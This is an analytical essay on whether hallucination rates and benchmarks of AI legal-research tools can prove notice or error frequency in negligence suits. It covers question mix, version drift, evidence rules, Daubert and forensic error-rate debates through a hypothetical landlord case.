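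The same arithmetic might reconcile the Stanford audit's 33% hallucination rate for Westlaw with Thomson Reuters's claim of roughly 90% accuracy. If the tool failed on 5% of routine questions and 55% of hard ones, a test with 56% hard questions would give a failure rate of 33%, and ordinary use with 10% hard questions would give 10%. The 5% and 55% are invented, so this shows only that the question mix could explain the whole difference. Thomson Reuters could show whether it does by publishing its error rate for each type of question and how often customers ask each type.

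A change of mix can also reverse a ranking:

| | Routine questions | Hard questions | Even mix | 90% routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 5% | 50% | 27.5% | 9.5% |
| Tool B | 12% | 30% | 21% | 13.8% |

Tool B scores better on the test, but Tool A is better for most customers. A ranking is safe from this problem only if one tool does better on every type of question people ask.

The formula works only if the rate for each type stays the same outside the test. It fails if the hard questions in a benchmark are law school puzzles and the hard questions at a firm involve a 60-page lease. The formula also counts each question once, but a company's customers may ask the same thing thousands of times. A chatbot that answers a question correctly 99.9% of the time still has about a 10% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in 100 attempts. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over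 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. For an airline whose customers keep asking about the same refund policy, that kind of score is more useful than average accuracy.

### Errors that somebody catches

Two groups of users can see the same error rate and suffer very different amounts of harm:

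rate of harm = error rate × share of errors nobody catches × share of uncaught errors that cause a loss

Suppose a research tool is wrong 13% of the time and lawyers catch 19 out of 20 of its errors. Only 0.65% of its answers would then put an error into their work. A transcription tool that is wrong in 1% of clips would have a higher final error rate if nobody replayed the recordings, because all of its errors would remain. The research tool itself would still be wrong 13% of the time, so a vendor that sold it to people who don't check its answers would have to expect far more harm.

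Checking also depends on the quality of the citations. Voss mentions an October 2026 study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which, on the three lowest-ranked platforms, a cited source was more likely to be wrong than the answer. A careful user of those platforms might lose time or reject a correct answer because the cited source doesn't support it. The lawyer in the landlord's case had a link to the right judgment, so checking would have worked.

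For someone who has already complained about a false answer, the rate at which a model repeats reported errors would be better evidence than a broader hallucination rate. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra repeats the specific errors users had flagged in an earlier model significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol does. If Walters had reported the false embezzlement story and ChatGPT had then repeated it, this kind of rate would have shown how well OpenAI's corrections usually worked.

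### What carries over

A kind of error found in one task or field will usually occur in another if the same mechanism is at work in both. Rankings carry over less reliably, because a change in search, scoring or question mix can reverse them. The rate itself can be applied to a new setting only with evidence about that setting, such as what its users ask and how the tool performs on each type of question.

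The landlord's best argument is a transfer of the first kind. The Stanford audit found that tools that had retrieved a real case could still state the opposite of its holding. Any tool that fetches a document and then writes about it can similarly produce a sentence that the document doesn't support. In 2024, a reasonable vendor of such a tool should have expected the same mistake, even if the audit hadn't covered its product and its customers practiced a different area of law.

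Later evidence supports this. All eight retrieval systems that Das and colleagues tested made claims their evidence didn't support, and the CoCounsel brief in *Farris* misrepresented real cases. The clinical notes had a related problem, since they included sentences that weren't supported by the consultation the model was given. But the rates Das and colleagues found ranged from 8% to 48%. An expert who applied the audit's 17% for Lexis+ AI to those systems would have overestimated the lowest rate by a factor of two and underestimated the highest by a factor of nearly three.

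The argument is weaker when the errors arise in different ways. A chatbot without a database can invent a case, so its hallucination rate is weak evidence about a tool that cites only cases it has retrieved. The PersonQA figure behind the percentage in *Noland* was an even poorer match for the brief in that case.

If the landlord had no lawyer and typed the whole story into a general chatbot, a high score on a legal benchmark would not transfer to that use, even if the developer cited it in its defense. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that such scores represent the best case, because a lawyer has already put the facts in a sensible order, removed the irrelevant ones and made the legal question clear. The landlord might bury the date of the notice in a long complaint about the tenant, or leave it out.

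Lou and Shin collect evidence that the way a prompt is written affects how well models perform. In one study they cite, models given incomplete prompts assumed the missing facts without saying so and answered 41.1% of the time, and accuracy fell by as much as 20 percentage points. In another, typing and grammar mistakes reduced performance by roughly 20% to 33%. Lou and Shin also rewrote a sample of multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams, to resemble what people without lawyers write, and the three models they tested performed worse.

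Some of that research is old, and a newer chatbot may be more likely to ask when the landlord served notice. These studies don't show how large the gap is for a current model, but its direction is fairly clear. The person who writes the confusing question is also less likely than a lawyer to notice a wrong answer. The Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado involved a similar mismatch, because the company trained its AI-text detector on academic writing but sold it for general use.

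The developer's score would therefore be poor evidence that the risk to the landlord was small. The landlord could make better use of the score, because if the chatbot got 10% of the benchmark's tidy questions wrong, the developer had reason to expect that people without lawyers would get wrong answers at least that often on questions of similar difficulty.

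## Does a rate outlast the model version it measured?

A hallucination rate describes one version of a product at the time someone tested it. Companies replace those versions every few months or weeks, often under the same product name. An old rate can still prove that a vendor knew its tool made a certain kind of mistake, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a later version makes that mistake.

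### What changes under one name

Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reports that Google replaced Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 4 Neon in the Gemini app in November 2026. Neon was Google's fourth new model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A hallucination rate measured on Argon would not describe the app after the switch, although the app kept its name.

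Google announced that change, but *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines changes that companies don't announce. A developer may retrain a model or compress it to run more cheaply. The company running the product may rewrite the model's standing instructions, change the filters that block some answers, send some questions to a cheaper model or adjust how the system searches for documents. Any of these could affect whether the landlord's tool reports a holding correctly.

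A vendor that rents its model from a developer may not know that the model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that developers update models, safety policies and servers without changing the address that a customer's software connects to.

The tools' answers changed while Magesh and colleagues were auditing them, particularly those of Lexis+ AI, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was a new base model or the vendor's own engineering. The 17% rate for Lexis+ AI may therefore mix results from more than one version.

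Outsiders can rarely match a published result to the version customers are using. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the evaluated system. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" without specifying which dated version OpenAI tested. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. The study relied on public information, so developers may have better internal records, which a plaintiff could demand before trial.

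### How much do models drift?

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models over more than four months. The researchers sent short prompts and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to possible next words. They identified 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models (about 15%). This method can detect that something changed, but not whether the answers became more accurate.

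The gaps CodingFleet reported between hosts could have been due to chance, but some such gaps are real. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (November 2026) reported that 24 of 103 hosted versions of openly available models scored statistically below the company's own copies of the same models. Besides compressing models, hosts sometimes limit answer length to save money, and some introduce bugs.

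Changes in accuracy can be large. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that GPT-4 correctly identified numbers as prime or composite 84% of the time in March 2023 and 51% of the time in June, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. Both models are now obsolete, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent example, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 under one model name twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the mix of helpful and harmful behavior had flipped by the second test.

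A model can give different answers to the same question without having been updated. The same paper notes that a single version in Chen and colleagues' study gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time in one measurement and 7.0% in another. If the landlord's lawyer repeats the question a year later and gets the right answer, the vendor may have fixed the tool, or the answer may have changed by chance.

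### Newer versions are sometimes worse

A vendor may argue that an old rate is a worst case because models keep improving. OpenAI's results on AA-Omniscience, the factual test that counts wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, don't support that assumption:

| Model | Version of the test | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 92% |
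| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Revised | 59% |

The first figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) confirms that the rate rose with the next model, although accuracy improved slightly. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the fall to 51%, along with a four-point gain in accuracy. OpenAI's own test also showed a large improvement between those two models.

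The last increase is less certain because the test changed. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected others. The average model's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, fell by two points, and the median fell by 0.6. If GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each answered about 60% of the questions correctly, an eight-point rise in the hallucination rate would lower the net score by only about three points. The new questions could therefore explain much of the increase. An expert would need GPT-6 Astra's rate on the revised test to settle this.

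On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the hallucination rate of Google's models rose from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. But Voss's article gave 4.2% for Carbon, possibly because Voss used a result from the original test or confused the two models. Carbon's 11% rate and net score of 54 imply that it answered about 4.6% of all the questions incorrectly, twice the maximum implied by Voss's figure. Carbon still had the highest net score on the test, so a higher hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean that a product is worse overall.

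A rate can also become outdated when the law changes, even if the product stays the same. LLRX describes a law school exam in which OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. That answer would have been correct before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. A legal tool that can search current cases is less exposed to this problem, but only if it finds the new ruling and follows it.

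### The legal tools tested in 2024

In April 2026, LLRX urged caution about the Stanford audit and said it did not appear to apply to current products. The audit looks more recent than it is because its journal version appeared in April 2025, about a year after most of the testing and three months after LexisNexis released Protégé. A lawyer who cites it as a 2025 study should add that it tested products from the spring of 2024.

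The audit also left out the second-generation Lexis+ AI, which LexisNexis released with the announcement that "our promise is not perfection". The announcement would help a plaintiff show that the company expected the new version to make some mistakes, but not how many.

A vendor could also correct the particular errors found in the audit without fixing their cause. Magesh and colleagues warn about this, and about models learning the questions used to test them. Since the researchers have released their data, a convincing re-test would need new questions. Even a score of 100% on the old ones might reflect only corrections or training specific to those questions.

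### The date of knowledge

Courts judge a defendant by what a reasonable person could have known when the defendant acted. The leading English example is *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Two patients were paralyzed in 1947 after a hospital gave them a spinal anesthetic contaminated with phenol, which had seeped through invisible cracks in the glass containers. Doctors did not generally know of this danger until a textbook described it in 1951. The Court of Appeal ruled for the hospital, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that kept storing the containers in phenol after the textbook's warning could be negligent.

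The textbook in *Roe* resembles a published hallucination study. Before the textbook appeared, a defendant might reasonably have been unaware of the risk, but that excuse became much weaker afterward.

### One year in the life of the landlord's tool

Suppose researchers test version 1 of the tool in January and publish a 20% hallucination rate in March. In June the vendor releases version 2 and announces that it is more accurate. In September version 2 gives the landlord's lawyer the false answer about late notice, and the landlord loses the case. In December a second study reports a rate of 12% for version 2.

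The value of each document depends on when the tool gave the false answer. The table adds two other possible dates for comparison:

| Document | False answer in February (version 1) | False answer in April (version 1) | False answer in September (version 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, March | Good evidence of the rate, but not of actual knowledge | Good evidence of the rate and of notice | Good evidence of notice, weak evidence of the rate |
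| Vendor's announcement, June | Some evidence that a fix was possible | Some evidence that a fix was possible | Evidence that the vendor knew about errors, but not of the rate |
| Second study, December | Very weak evidence of the rate | Very weak evidence of the rate | Best evidence of the rate, but not of notice |

The landlord needs both studies for the September answer. The first proves that the vendor had reason to know about this kind of mistake, and the second gives the best estimate of how often version 2 made it. The vendor can fairly object that it couldn't have read the second study in September. The landlord would reply that the vendor could have run a similar test before releasing version 2 in June, and that a reasonable vendor would have done so after the first study.

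The December study's 12% rate applies to the lawyer's September use only if the study tested the same system. If the vendor changed the search software in October without announcing it, the rate might be too high or too low for September. The vendor's release records could show whether the system changed, but an outside expert probably couldn't tell without them.

If version 2 had a hallucination rate of only 0.1% when tested in December, the landlord could still prove that the vendor knew about the risk, but would find it harder to show that the vendor should have done more to reduce it.

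### Should the vendor have to prove a cure?

The landlord might argue that once a study has found a serious risk, the vendor should have to prove it fixed the problem. The vendor chose to keep selling the tool and has the test results, the usage logs and the release history. Without such a rule, a vendor could dismiss every study as outdated by renaming the product or making a small update. The landlord would have to pay for a new study each time, and might never get access to the version that caused the harm.

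The vendor would reply that, under this rule, it could rebuild the whole system and still have to answer for a 2024 percentage in 2030. The rule would also leave companies that let researchers test their products worse off than those that refused, which would discourage companies from granting access.

Under ordinary negligence law, the plaintiff keeps the burden of proving breach. But a judge or jury may infer that a known condition continued if nothing suggests that it changed, though this inference weakens with time and with each substantial update. An old rate could therefore justify expecting some evidence from the vendor without requiring the vendor to disprove negligence.

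That evidence need not be expensive. If a tool answers 35 randomly chosen, typical questions without a hallucination, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that its rate on such questions is below 8.3%. That was the rate at which checking every answer paid for itself in the earlier example. About 300 answers without a hallucination would support a rate below 1%. Grading 300 answers at five minutes each and $100 an hour would cost $2,500. Difficult legal questions would take longer to grade, but the cost would still be modest for a vendor with thousands of customers. If the vendor updated the tool and never checked whether the known errors had stopped, a jury could reasonably hold that against the vendor.

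Only some updates should require a full test. Abraham and Bucknall criticize rules that depend on a "material change" without defining the term. They propose a full re-evaluation when a model's capabilities or refusals change beyond a set threshold, updated documentation when its behavior drifts, and a public log entry when the company changes a component such as the search system. They acknowledge that companies could learn to pass the chosen tests while their products changed in other ways. In the landlord's case, a new search system might deserve more than a log entry, because it could considerably change the tool's error rate.

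### Duties after the sale

A vendor may also have to warn users about risks it learns of after selling a product. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, a seller should give such a warning if a reasonable seller would. That depends mainly on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify users who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them effectively, and on whether the risk justifies the burden of warning them. American courts differ on how far they accept this duty.

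An online research tool easily meets several of these conditions. The vendor knows who its subscribers are and can put a warning on their screens the same day. It may also have a record of their earlier questions and answers. Suppose the vendor discovered, between the lawyer's search and the landlord's hearing, that the tool had been reporting the opposite of what certain appeal cases held. It could search its logs for affected answers and alert the lawyers who had received them. Fixing the tool alone would not help a lawyer who had already copied the wrong rule into a brief.

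The vendor's best defense would be that lawyers already knew AI tools make mistakes. The sanctions cases show that a general warning would add little. Telling a lawyer that a particular answer misreported a particular case would be far more useful, and the lawyer could not have been expected to know about that error.

The duty to warn is broader than the duty to repair. The Restatement generally requires a recall only when the government orders one, though a seller that recalls a product voluntarily must do so carefully. The difference between the two duties matters less for an online tool, because the vendor provides new answers every day. If the vendor knows in September that version 2 reports the opposite of what courts held, a plaintiff can argue that continuing to provide those answers is a new act of carelessness, whatever the vendor knew when it sold the subscription.

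The restatement's comments also say that constantly monitoring products after sale is usually too burdensome to require. That reasoning is less convincing for hosted software than for a machine in a customer's factory. *Log Probability Tracking* estimates that checking one rented model every hour costs 14 cents a year. The checks would alert the vendor to a possible change in the model, and the vendor could then test whether its tool was making more mistakes. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic checks that block an update if it fails the customer's own safety and performance standards. The vendor can monitor the model only if the developer exposes the necessary data, and can block an update only if the developer lets the vendor delay it.

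The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers responsible for defects caused by software updates within their control. It does not cover purely financial losses like the landlord's. The American restatement's rule on later warnings likewise concerns harm to people or property, so the landlord would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence or on the vendor's contract with the law firm.

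## Would a court admit a published rate, and for what?

American judges admit evidence for a particular purpose, so a study can be admissible to prove one thing but not another. A judge would probably let the landlord use a published hallucination rate to show that the vendor knew of the risk. It would be much harder to get the rate admitted as evidence of how often the vendor's tool fails.

The basic requirement is relevance, and it is easy to meet. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have largely copied, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Rule 403 still lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. If the judge admits a study for one purpose only, Rule 105 requires the judge to tell the jury so if the other side asks.

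### The study as a warning

*Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* defines hearsay in federal courts as a statement that someone made outside the current trial or hearing and that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". Courts generally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement.

The landlord can offer the Stanford audit to show that the vendor had read about tools reversing the holdings of cases. The hearsay rule doesn't apply when the audit is used for this purpose, because the vendor had the warning whether or not the audit's percentages were right. Similarly, if a customer tells a shop manager that there is water on the floor and a second customer then slips, the second customer can repeat the remark in court to show that the manager had been warned, but not to show that the floor was wet.

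The landlord must show that the warning reached the vendor. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that a statement offered to prove someone's state of mind matters only if that person heard it. An internal vendor email about the audit would be enough. Without one, the landlord could argue that any competent vendor would have known of the audit, since LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both responded to it publicly in 2024.

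The vendor's best objection is under Rule 403. Jurors who hear "33%" may treat it as the tool's real failure rate, whatever the judge tells them. A judge could deal with this by admitting the audit's description of the errors without the percentages. The landlord would lose little, because notice depends mainly on the kind of error. The study would not prove that the vendor's tool had the same problem, but the false answer about late notice is evidence that it did.

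The landlord may not need a study. Rule 201 lets a judge take judicial notice of a fact that is not subject to reasonable dispute, and jurors in a civil case must then accept it. By 2026, a judge could probably take notice that language models sometimes state falsehoods, but almost certainly not of a particular hallucination rate, since the rate depends on how hallucination is defined, which test is used and which version of the product is tested.

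### The vendor's own numbers

A company can't use the hearsay rule to keep its own published rate out of evidence when an opponent offers it. *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay* exempts a statement offered against the party that made it, including an employee's statement about a matter within the scope of their job. In a suit against Thomson Reuters, a plaintiff could offer the company's claim of "approximately 90%" accuracy as true, along with Dahn's remarks about errors in the Westlaw tool.

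The exemption also covers a statement that a party "adopted or believed to be true". LexisNexis used the Stanford audit in its marketing, so a plaintiff could argue that the company adopted the audit's results. LexisNexis would reply that it adopted only the favorable comparison with Thomson Reuters, not the 17% hallucination rate. That reply is fair, but it would be awkward to make in front of a jury.

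A company can't use this exemption to offer its own figures in its defense. Thomson Reuters would need a witness who could explain how it measured the 90%, and the plaintiff could then ask about the questions and definitions it didn't publish.

The exemption for an opposing party's statements doesn't cover other companies' statements either. If the landlord's vendor rents its model from OpenAI, the exemption covers OpenAI's published hallucination rate in a suit against OpenAI, but the rate is hearsay against the vendor if the landlord offers it as true. That could change if the vendor had repeated the rate in its own marketing.

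Rule 106 protects companies from selective quotation. If a plaintiff reads out one of OpenAI's 2026 rates, OpenAI can insist that the jury immediately hear its warning that the test does not measure errors in ordinary use. Someone may still have to explain to the jury whether the rate counts individual claims or whole answers.

### When the rate has to be true

If the landlord wants the jury to accept an outside study's rate as accurate, an expert will normally have to testify. Under Rule 702, the expert's knowledge must help the jury, and the opinion must rest on sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since 2023 the rule has stated that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains that many courts had been leaving such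 questions to the jury.

The expert need not have run the study. Rule 703 allows experts to rely on hearsay that others in their field would reasonably rely on, but limits how much of it they can repeat to the jury. Another rule allows an expert to read out passages from a journal article once someone has established it as a reliable authority.

The Supreme Court described how judges should assess such testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether the nausea drug Bendectin caused birth defects. It suggested several considerations and said they were not a checklist. Suppose the landlord's expert uses the 2024 audit as a measure of a tool sold in 2026:

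| *Daubert* consideration | The audit as a study of 2024 tools | The audit as a measure of a 2026 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | The researchers released half of their data, so others can check the grading | No public re-test of the current products seems to exist |
| Peer review | A journal accepted it in March 2025 | The reviewers assessed findings about the 2024 tools |
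| Known or potential error rate | A second grader agreed with 85.4% of a sample of grades | Nobody knows how far the old rates are from the new ones |
| Standards | The researchers registered their questions and defined each grade | No accepted method converts an old rate into a current one |
| General acceptance | Researchers often cite it, though the vendors dispute its question mix | LLRX advises caution because the products have changed |

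The "error rate" in *Daubert* is the error rate of the expert's method, which here is the grading of the tool's answers, not the tool's hallucination rate. A finding that 33% of answers contain hallucinations therefore doesn't make the audit itself unreliable.

*Daubert* also requires the evidence to fit the question. In the Court's example, an expert on the phases of the moon could help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night, unless there were good grounds for linking the two. Similarly, the audit fits the question of whether retrieval tools could state the opposite of a court's holding in 2024, but not how often a rebuilt tool did so in 2026.

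In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude expert testimony that went too far beyond the data. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed a different type of cancer. The justices explained that a court may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

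An expert who applied the audit's 17% to 33% range to the landlord's tool would leave the same sort of gap, because the expert couldn't say whether changes to such tools since 2024 had raised or lowered the rate. A judge should exclude that opinion even if the landlord argues that no better figure exists because the vendor never published one, since the lack of a better figure doesn't make the old one accurate.

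The expert could close the gap by testing the version the lawyer used, if it still exists. Magesh and colleagues note that legal AI products have far more restrictive conditions of use than AI systems in other fields. A litigant has an advantage over outside researchers because the federal rules of procedure let one party request access to another's electronic information to test or sample it.

The expert could also offer the narrower opinion that by 2026 a competent vendor would have known that a tool can retrieve the right judgment and still report the opposite of its holding, and would have tested for that mistake. The audit supports this opinion well, even if every product in it has since changed.

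### Other people's accidents

Courts dealt with a similar problem long before AI. Someone injured by a defective tire, for example, may want to tell the jury about other tires that failed. The Tenth Circuit (1999) stated the usual rule that other accidents may help prove notice or a defect if their circumstances were "substantially similar" to those of the accident in the case.

Many courts relax this requirement when the plaintiff is only trying to prove notice. In *Edwards v. Permobil, Inc.* (E.D. La. 2013), a federal trial court in Louisiana explained that "reasonable similarity" is enough if the plaintiff offers an earlier accident only to show that the defendant was aware of a danger. A less similar accident can still alert a company to a danger, but it is weaker evidence that the company's product has a particular defect.

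The law already uses this test to decide whether a rate measured under one set of conditions is evidence about another. It leads to much the same result as the statistics do. If a rival's retrieval tool reversed a holding, that error should be similar enough to put the landlord's vendor on notice, because the vendor's own tool could make the same mistake. To prove how often the vendor's tool makes it, the landlord would need results for the same version of the tool on similar questions. OpenAI's PersonQA, which tests facts about people, would be weak evidence of either notice or frequency.

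The relaxed standard has limits, and not every court applies it. Mondaq's *Alaska Federal Court Excludes Evidence Of Not Substantially Similar Events* describes a lawsuit over a 2013 plane crash that the plaintiffs blamed on an engine part. The judge found five other accidents and incidents too dissimilar and excluded them, even as evidence of notice. In *Cooper Tire & Rubber Co. v. Crosby* (2001), the Supreme Court of Georgia found no precedent for a sliding scale wide enough to admit "barely" similar occurrences.

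Dates matter too. In *Croskey v. BMW of North America, et al*, the trial judge admitted evidence of similar incidents only if they happened before the plaintiff's accident and BMW knew about them. The plaintiff appealed, mainly because he wanted to use other incidents to prove a design defect. His distinction is sensible, because a later incident can't have warned BMW but may still be evidence of a defect that already existed. For the same reason, the December study in the landlord's timeline is useful even though it came too late to give the vendor notice.

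A benchmark differs from a list of accidents because researchers set out to provoke the errors and nobody gets hurt. A judge might therefore assess a benchmark only under Rule 702. But a benchmark also records how many times nothing went wrong, which a list of accidents usually does not.

Vendors face a similar test if they want to rely on a good safety record. In a case involving Black & Decker, the Third Circuit explained that a defendant who wants to offer evidence that there were no earlier accidents must show that people used substantially identical products in similar circumstances. The defendant must also tell the court how widely people used the product and show that it would probably have heard about any accidents. A legal research vendor that had answered a million questions and received few complaints would have difficulty meeting that last requirement, because a lawyer who doesn't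 notice a false answer won't report it.

### What counts as an error in a firearms lab

Courts have the most experience with disputed error rates in forensic science. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed several forensic methods and distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if good studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a known error rate. It has validity as applied if the examiner could use it reliably and did so in the case at hand.

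The landlord's expert has to answer similar questions. A well-designed audit can show that its method measures hallucinations reliably, but the expert must still connect the result to the tool, version and kind of question in dispute. Sound studies of the same method can also produce very different rates. PCAST reported that false matches in fingerprint analysis could be as frequent as one in 306 based on one study and one in 18 based on another.

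Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. They can also answer "inconclusive", which resembles a language model's abstention. In a study by the Ames Laboratory, 218 examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly ruled out a match in 1,421 of these, called 735 inconclusive and wrongly declared a match in 22. The error rate depends on what one does with the 735:

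| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as acceptable answers | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 ÷ 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Counted as errors | 757 ÷ 2,178 | 34.8% |

PCAST left them out. It also concluded that firearms analysis had not yet met its standard for foundational validity, because this was the only appropriately designed study.

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer is a mistake when the marks contain enough information to rule out a match. If inconclusive answers never counted as errors, an examiner could get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" every time. Examiners who know they are being tested may also avoid risky answers they would have given in a real case, which would make the published rate too low.

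Alex Biedermann and Kyriakos Kotsoglou replied that calling an inconclusive decision an error is a contradiction in terms, because the examiner hasn't asserted anything about which gun fired the bullet. There is also a practical case for counting inconclusive answers separately from false matches, because an inconclusive answer may be unhelpful, but a false match can send an innocent person to prison. A rate of 34.8% doesn't show how rare the false matches were.

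The second view seems to define an error better, but it doesn't justify using the 1.0% rate in every case. Jurors who hear that an examiner declared a match need to know how reliable such declarations are, so counting hundreds of inconclusive answers as successes misleads them. The landlord is in a similar position, because the tool gave the lawyer a direct answer. An expert should report all three counts and explain which rate fits the question before the court.

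Judges can also limit how strongly an expert states a conclusion. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland considered the dispute over inconclusive answers and held 4–3 that an examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. Other courts still admit firearms testimony, often with such limits. A judge could similarly let the landlord's expert testify that retrieval tools make this kind of mistake, but not that the vendor's tool does so 17% of the time.

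### Was this particular answer false?

Suppose the jury accepts that the tool hallucinates in 17% of its answers. If that were the only evidence, the answer about late notice would have an 83% chance of being right. The landlord would lose on this point, because a civil plaintiff generally has to prove that each element of the claim is more likely true than not.

Even a hallucination rate above 50% wouldn't prove that a particular answer was false. Dahl and colleagues found that GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of their questions about federal cases. If that rate were enough to prove any one answer false, it would also prove the other 42% false. Courts have long resisted this kind of reasoning. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off the road at night, and the defendant ran the only bus line with a franchise for that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that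 this was not enough to prove the bus was the defendant's, even if the odds favored that conclusion.

The landlord can avoid all this by reading the judgment aloud. Anyone can compare the tool's answer with the holding, so the hallucination rate adds nothing. In this respect the case is easier than *Joiner*, because no one can tell by looking at a tumor whether PCBs caused it.

The rate becomes more useful if no record of the answer survives. Imagine that the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, the lawyer kept no copy, and only the brief with the false rule remains. The lawyer blames the tool, but the vendor argues that the tool was right and the lawyer misread it. If the lawyer always copied the tool's false answers, the chance that the tool was to blame is:

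h ÷ (h + (1 − h) × m)

Here h is how often the tool makes this kind of mistake, and m is how often the lawyer turns a correct answer into the wrong rule. The result can fall on either side of 50%:

| Tool's error rate (h) | Lawyer's error rate (m) | Chance that the tool was to blame |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 5% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The lawyer's error rate matters as much as the tool's, and no benchmark measures it. A court might also be reluctant to decide the case on such a calculation alone, for the same reason as in *Smith*. The landlord would have stronger evidence by combining the calculation with the lawyer's testimony and a new test. An expert could put the same question to the same version of the tool 100 times. If the tool reversed the holding 60 times, that would be much stronger evidence than its average error rate across all legal questions.

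The missing log could also help the landlord. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it doesn't, and the lost records can't be replaced, a federal judge can order measures to make up for the harm. To tell jurors to presume that a lost log was unfavorable to the company, the judge must first find that the company intended to deprive the other side of it. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit usually wouldn't justify either step.

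### Does this punish the vendors that measure?

A vendor that publishes its hallucination rate gives the landlord proof of notice and a figure that the hearsay rule won't exclude, while a competitor that never tests its product provides neither. Och similarly warns in *Negligence & AI*, when discussing companies' internal AI policies, that plaintiffs may present a public commitment to best practices as a duty the company failed to meet. Companies may measure less if honest measurement leads to liability.

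The rules of evidence already give some protection to companies that fix their products. Under Rule 407, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If the landlord had lost the case in May because of an answer from version 1, and the vendor had released a more accurate version 2 in June, the landlord couldn't use that release to show that the vendor had been careless. The landlord could still mention version 2 if the vendor claimed that no improvement had been feasible. OpenAI's expert came close to that claim in *Walters* when he said that preventing every error was nearly impossible.

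Rule 407 doesn't protect the September answer in the original timeline, because the vendor released version 2 before the harm. It probably doesn't protect test results either. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), the Tenth Circuit held that a test done after an accident was not a remedial measure. Testing may lead to a repair, but it doesn't make the product safer by itself.

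Companies have also asked courts to recognize a privilege for self-critical analysis, which would let them keep candid internal reviews out of lawsuits. The idea comes largely from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings that reviewed patients' care. Few federal courts have extended it far. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect routine safety reviews from before an accident, partly because companies already have good reasons to conduct them. A vendor may be able to withhold tests that its lawyers commissioned for a lawsuit, but not the ordinary tests it runs before releasing a product.

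The main reply to the objection is that a company can be negligent for failing to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. A vendor that avoided testing would also have no results to offer in its defense, and outsiders might test the product anyway. Och expects risk assessments, test protocols and monitoring records to matter when courts decide what was foreseeable, and they may help the companies that kept them.

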